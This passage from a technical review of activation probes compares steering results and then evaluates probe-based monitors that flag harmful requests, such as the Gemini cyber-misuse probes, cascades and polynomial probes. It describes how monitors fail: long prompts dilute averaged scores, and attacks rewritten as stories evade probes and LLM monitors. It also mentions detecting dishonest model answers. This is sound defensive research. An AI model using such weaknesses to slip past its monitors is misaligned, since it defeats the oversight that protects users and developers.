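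The MLP probe's top-ten score of 39.6% for capitals is also hard to interpret. Nadaf tested the probe on countries that were not in its training data, and because each country has its own capital, most of the correct answers were probably missing from its training labels too.

In the other five cases, steering succeeded although none of the decoders could read the answer. The decoders read the model's vectors on prompts without solved examples, where the model may not have computed the answer at all, so their failure need not mean that the answer was encoded in a complicated way. Nadaf suggests that a function vector works as an instruction that the remaining layers carry out. In support of this, the unembedding matrix maps the function vectors themselves to mostly meaningless tokens, even where steering is over 90% accurate.

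Billa (2026) seems to find the opposite in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Across 24 concept pairs on five models, the accuracy of the logit lens at its best layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, where the logit lens could not recover the answer.

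The two studies used different kinds of vector, which may explain the contrast. Billa subtracted the average for prompts with other answers from the average for prompts with the target answer, so the vector points towards a particular answer. It can raise that answer's probability directly if the unembedding matrix maps the vector's direction to that answer. Nadaf's vectors represent a task, and they worked best in early layers, where later layers could still carry out the task.

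Billa's results also show that linear decodability is not enough for steering. A logistic regression probe classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. A direction can separate the classes even if the rest of the model doesn't use it to produce the answer.

Like Nadaf, Billa interprets a gap between the logit lens and an MLP as a sign of nonlinear encoding. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the MLP reached 100% at its best layer and the logit lens 28%. But a tuned lens, which adds a learned linear correction before the unembedding, raised accuracy at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%. Much of the gap at that layer therefore came from information that was linearly encoded but not aligned with the output.

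Neither study provides the counterexample that Geiger and colleagues had not found. Both steered the models by adding fixed vectors. Neither changed a variable through a nonlinear code and checked whether the output changed to match, which Csordás and colleagues did with the magnitude code. The five cases in which Nadaf's MLP succeeded would be a natural place to run this test, after first using a linear probe to check whether the code is nonlinear at all.

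## Probes used as monitors of deployed models

A company that uses a probe to flag dangerous requests needs to know whether the probe works on new kinds of input, how much it costs to run and how many false alarms it raises. The main objection to powerful probes, that they may learn the task by themselves, matters little here because the company doesn't need to know whether the model or the probe recognised the danger. It also doesn't need to know whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

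False alarms matter because nearly all prompts are harmless. If 100 in every million prompts are attacks, a monitor that catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless prompts raises about 10,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore often report how many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%.

Almost any probe adds little computation, because it reuses activations that the deployed model has already computed. Running a second language model of the same size over every request would roughly double the computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that their probes need about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy. Even a probe with a million weights is tiny next to a model with billions, so saving computation is a weak reason on its own to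 insist on a linear probe.

It still matters which property of the text a probe detects. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. One probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after they deleted the word "emergency". A monitor that relies on such words will make mistakes wherever people use them differently.

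### Combining the scores of many tokens

A prompt has one activation vector per token, and a monitor has to turn them into a single score. The table lists six ways to do this, with hⱼ denoting the vector at token j.

| Design | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of w·hⱼ over all tokens |
| Last token | w·hⱼ at the final token |
| Max | highest w·hⱼ |
| Max of rolling means | highest average of w·hⱼ in any window of consecutive tokens |
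| Softmax | weighted average of w·hⱼ, with more weight on high scores |
| Attention | weighted average of v·hⱼ, with weights that depend on q·hⱼ |

All six probe designs compute weighted sums of each token's activations. Only the mean and last-token designs are linear overall, because the others take a maximum or use weights that depend on the activations.

McKenzie and colleagues compared these designs on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on text written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other data sets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. Attention, softmax and mean probes did best. The attention probe led narrowly, but the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the final test sets. Their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

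### The Gemini probes

The designs differ much more clearly on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their 3,175 training examples included no long prompts. They then tested the probes on harmful requests hidden in large amounts of code and on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

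Their attention probes first pass each token's vector through a small MLP. The group also designed a rolling attention probe, which takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs.

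One linear baseline averages the scores of all tokens. The other is trained the same way, but when it runs, it reports the highest value of a moving average that gives the newest token half the weight. For each design, the group trained probes with 100 random seeds and kept the probe that did best on validation data. The table shows error rates in per cent. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

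| Monitor | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: known jailbreaks | False alarms: ordinary long prompts | False alarms: harmless security conversations | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 75.4 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
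| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 2.0 |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack because it averages over tokens, not because it is linear. Suppose a probe scores 100 attack tokens at +10 and the other 899,900 tokens at −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the score of a harmless prompt. Attention weighting has the same problem, but only in longer prompts. If q·hⱼ is 5 higher for the attack tokens than for the others, each attack token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack tokens then make up 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.6% in one of 900,000.

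Taking the highest value avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to produce a misleading peak. If each harmless token has a one-in-ten-million chance of triggering the monitor, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 9% chance of triggering it. The moving-average probe caught almost all the long attacks but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Three probes that took the highest single-token value from each attention head flagged between 8% and 82% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling attention probe averages over ten tokens first, so a single odd token has less effect on the score.

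Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

These results are weaker evidence about whether a probe should process each vector nonlinearly, because the attention probes differ from the linear ones both in their MLP and in how they combine tokens. An MLP probe with plain averaging would separate the two effects, but the main results don't include one.

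The linear baselines may also have been poorly trained. In a further test on Gemma-2 9B, with data sets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kramár and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.975 for an attention probe and 0.814 for their linear probe. Ordinary logistic regression had reached 0.944 in the earlier study, so about four fifths of the apparent gap came from how they trained the linear probe. They explain that they had tuned their learning rates, batch sizes and regularisation for much larger probes.

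The reported training settings suggest what may have gone wrong. The optimiser, AdamW, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.0001 can move it by only about 0.1. In the usual version of AdamW, the weight decay of 0.003 shrinks the weights by 0.03% over the whole run. The short training time therefore limits the probe far more than the weight decay does. A linear probe also has no second layer to amplify its small weights.

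Google has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. They chose the rolling attention probe for their further experiments. They write that one version of it outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their results table its overall error is 2.5%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe's advantage is its cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower.

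A cascade combines a probe with a language model by using the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sending the cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. Neither monitor is robust against determined attackers. When a language model rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

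### A probe that adds terms when it is unsure

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build a cascade into a single probe, which they call a truncated polynomial classifier. It averages the token vectors into one vector z and computes

w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 up to a chosen degree and r from 1 to R. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The terms with k = 2 are squares of weighted sums, so they include products of pairs of activations, and those with k = 3 include products of three. These are polynomials of the kind that Lee and Kondor's theorem singles out, but with only R directions for each degree. With R = 64, the squared terms for Gemma-3-27B need about 344,000 weights instead of the millions in a full quadratic probe.

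The researchers first train the linear probe by logistic regression and freeze it. They then train the squared terms to improve its predictions, freeze those too, and repeat this for each degree up to 5, so that the classifier works at whatever degree it stops.

The monitor first computes the linear score and stops if the probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose it stops below 0.1 or above 0.9. A linear score of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60, so the monitor goes on to compute the squared terms. If these add 2.1, the score becomes 2.5 and the probability 0.92, so the monitor stops. In the tests on Gemma, this often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe. However, if the linear probe is confidently wrong, the monitor stops before computing the higher terms that might correct it.

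Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a monitor. The table shows F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five random seeds, using every polynomial term.

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Bilinear (products of pairs only) | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
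| MLP | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe has about as many weights as the MLP and outperforms it on all four models, but by at most 0.7 points. It beats the linear probe by 0.8 to 1.4 points on three models and by 0.04 on Qwen. On Gemma, it uses about 257 times as many weights as the linear probe. These differences are small for a test set of about 1,700 prompts, where an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two probes is probably smaller, since both are tested on the same prompts.

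The choice of layer can matter more than the polynomial probe's extra terms. On Gemma, the linear probe scored 88.0 at layer 32 and 86.9 at layer 40, a larger difference than the polynomial probe's lead at layer 32. Changing the layer doesn't increase the compute needed to run the probe.

Extra terms sometimes brought no benefit. On Qwen, they raised the F1 score on validation data from 95.8 to 97.6 but hardly changed it on the test set. The validation prompts were a random part of the training set, so the extra terms had apparently fitted patterns that did not carry over to the test set. On Llama-3.2-3B, the full polynomial scored below the bilinear probe and, at layer 8, marginally below the linear probe (84.4 against 84.5). Scores did not always rise with more terms, and they levelled off when the researchers continued to degree 10. With only one direction per degree, the polynomial often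 failed to improve on the linear probe.

The benefit was larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost ten points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals and on social stereotypes. It also did better on ToxicChat, a data set with a different definition of harm. There it caught 82% of the toxic prompts with a false-alarm rate of 8.0%, compared with 79% and 12.5% for the linear probe. So a more complex probe doesn't necessarily do worse on new data.

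### What a better monitor reveals about the model

If a nonlinear monitor detects more harm than a well-trained linear one, the activations contain useful information that a single linear readout misses. This doesn't show that the model reads that information nonlinearly, or that it uses it at all. The label "harmful" comes from a company's policy, and the model may never have computed whether an input fits that label.

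A policy might forbid explaining how to make a toxic chemical or giving out a private person's address. Suppose the model represents four features linearly: whether the text mentions a toxic chemical, mentions a private person, asks how to make something, or asks for an address. Asking where a chemical factory is or how a neighbour makes bread is harmless. Together, the two forbidden requests contain each of the four features once, and so do the two harmless ones, so no linear rule can separate the two pairs, as in the XOR example. A polynomial probe can separate them by multiplying "chemical" by "how to make" and "person" by "address". Its success would show that the four features are available, but it would not show that the model multiplies them.

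An attention probe can also succeed because it finds the right tokens, even if each token's vector encodes the property linearly. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared an attention probe with a linear one at predicting DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. At the best layer, the attention probe was right 88% of the time and the linear probe 32%. Both used the same learning rate and weight decay, which may have suited one better than the other.

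As a control, the researchers trained an attention probe on random labels. It reached only 28%, and they concluded that their attention probes read out information instead of doing extra computation. But no probe trained on random labels could learn to predict the real answers to new questions, however much it could compute, so this test, unlike a control task, doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise. Intervening on the information the attention probe finds would better test whether DeepSeek-R1 uses it.

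### When examples of harm are rare

Simple probes still have an advantage when training data is scarce. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the mean probe did best with small training sets, while attention and softmax probes needed more examples to overtake it. Adding data from the deployment setting to the synthetic training data helped a great deal, with clear improvement from as few as 32 examples.

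*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each token's vector by its angles to 600 reference vectors, so that a probe trained on one model can also work on another. In a test on a single model, an attention probe and a linear probe with averaging performed similarly, both in AUROC and at low false-alarm rates. The researchers suspect that the scarcity of harmful examples is a greater problem for the attention probe, because it must also learn which tokens to weight most heavily.

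A developer may have only a few confirmed cases of a model behaving dishonestly, but thousands of ordinary conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, imitated this situation with one to ten positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. They reasoned that a developer with so few examples could not spare any for validation, so they fixed the regularisation in advance, for instance using an L2 penalty with C = 1 for their linear probes.

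Compared with using equal numbers of each class, adding all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples. When tested on text messages instead of emails, the spam probes trained with all the negatives caught slightly less spam than those trained on equal numbers, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.
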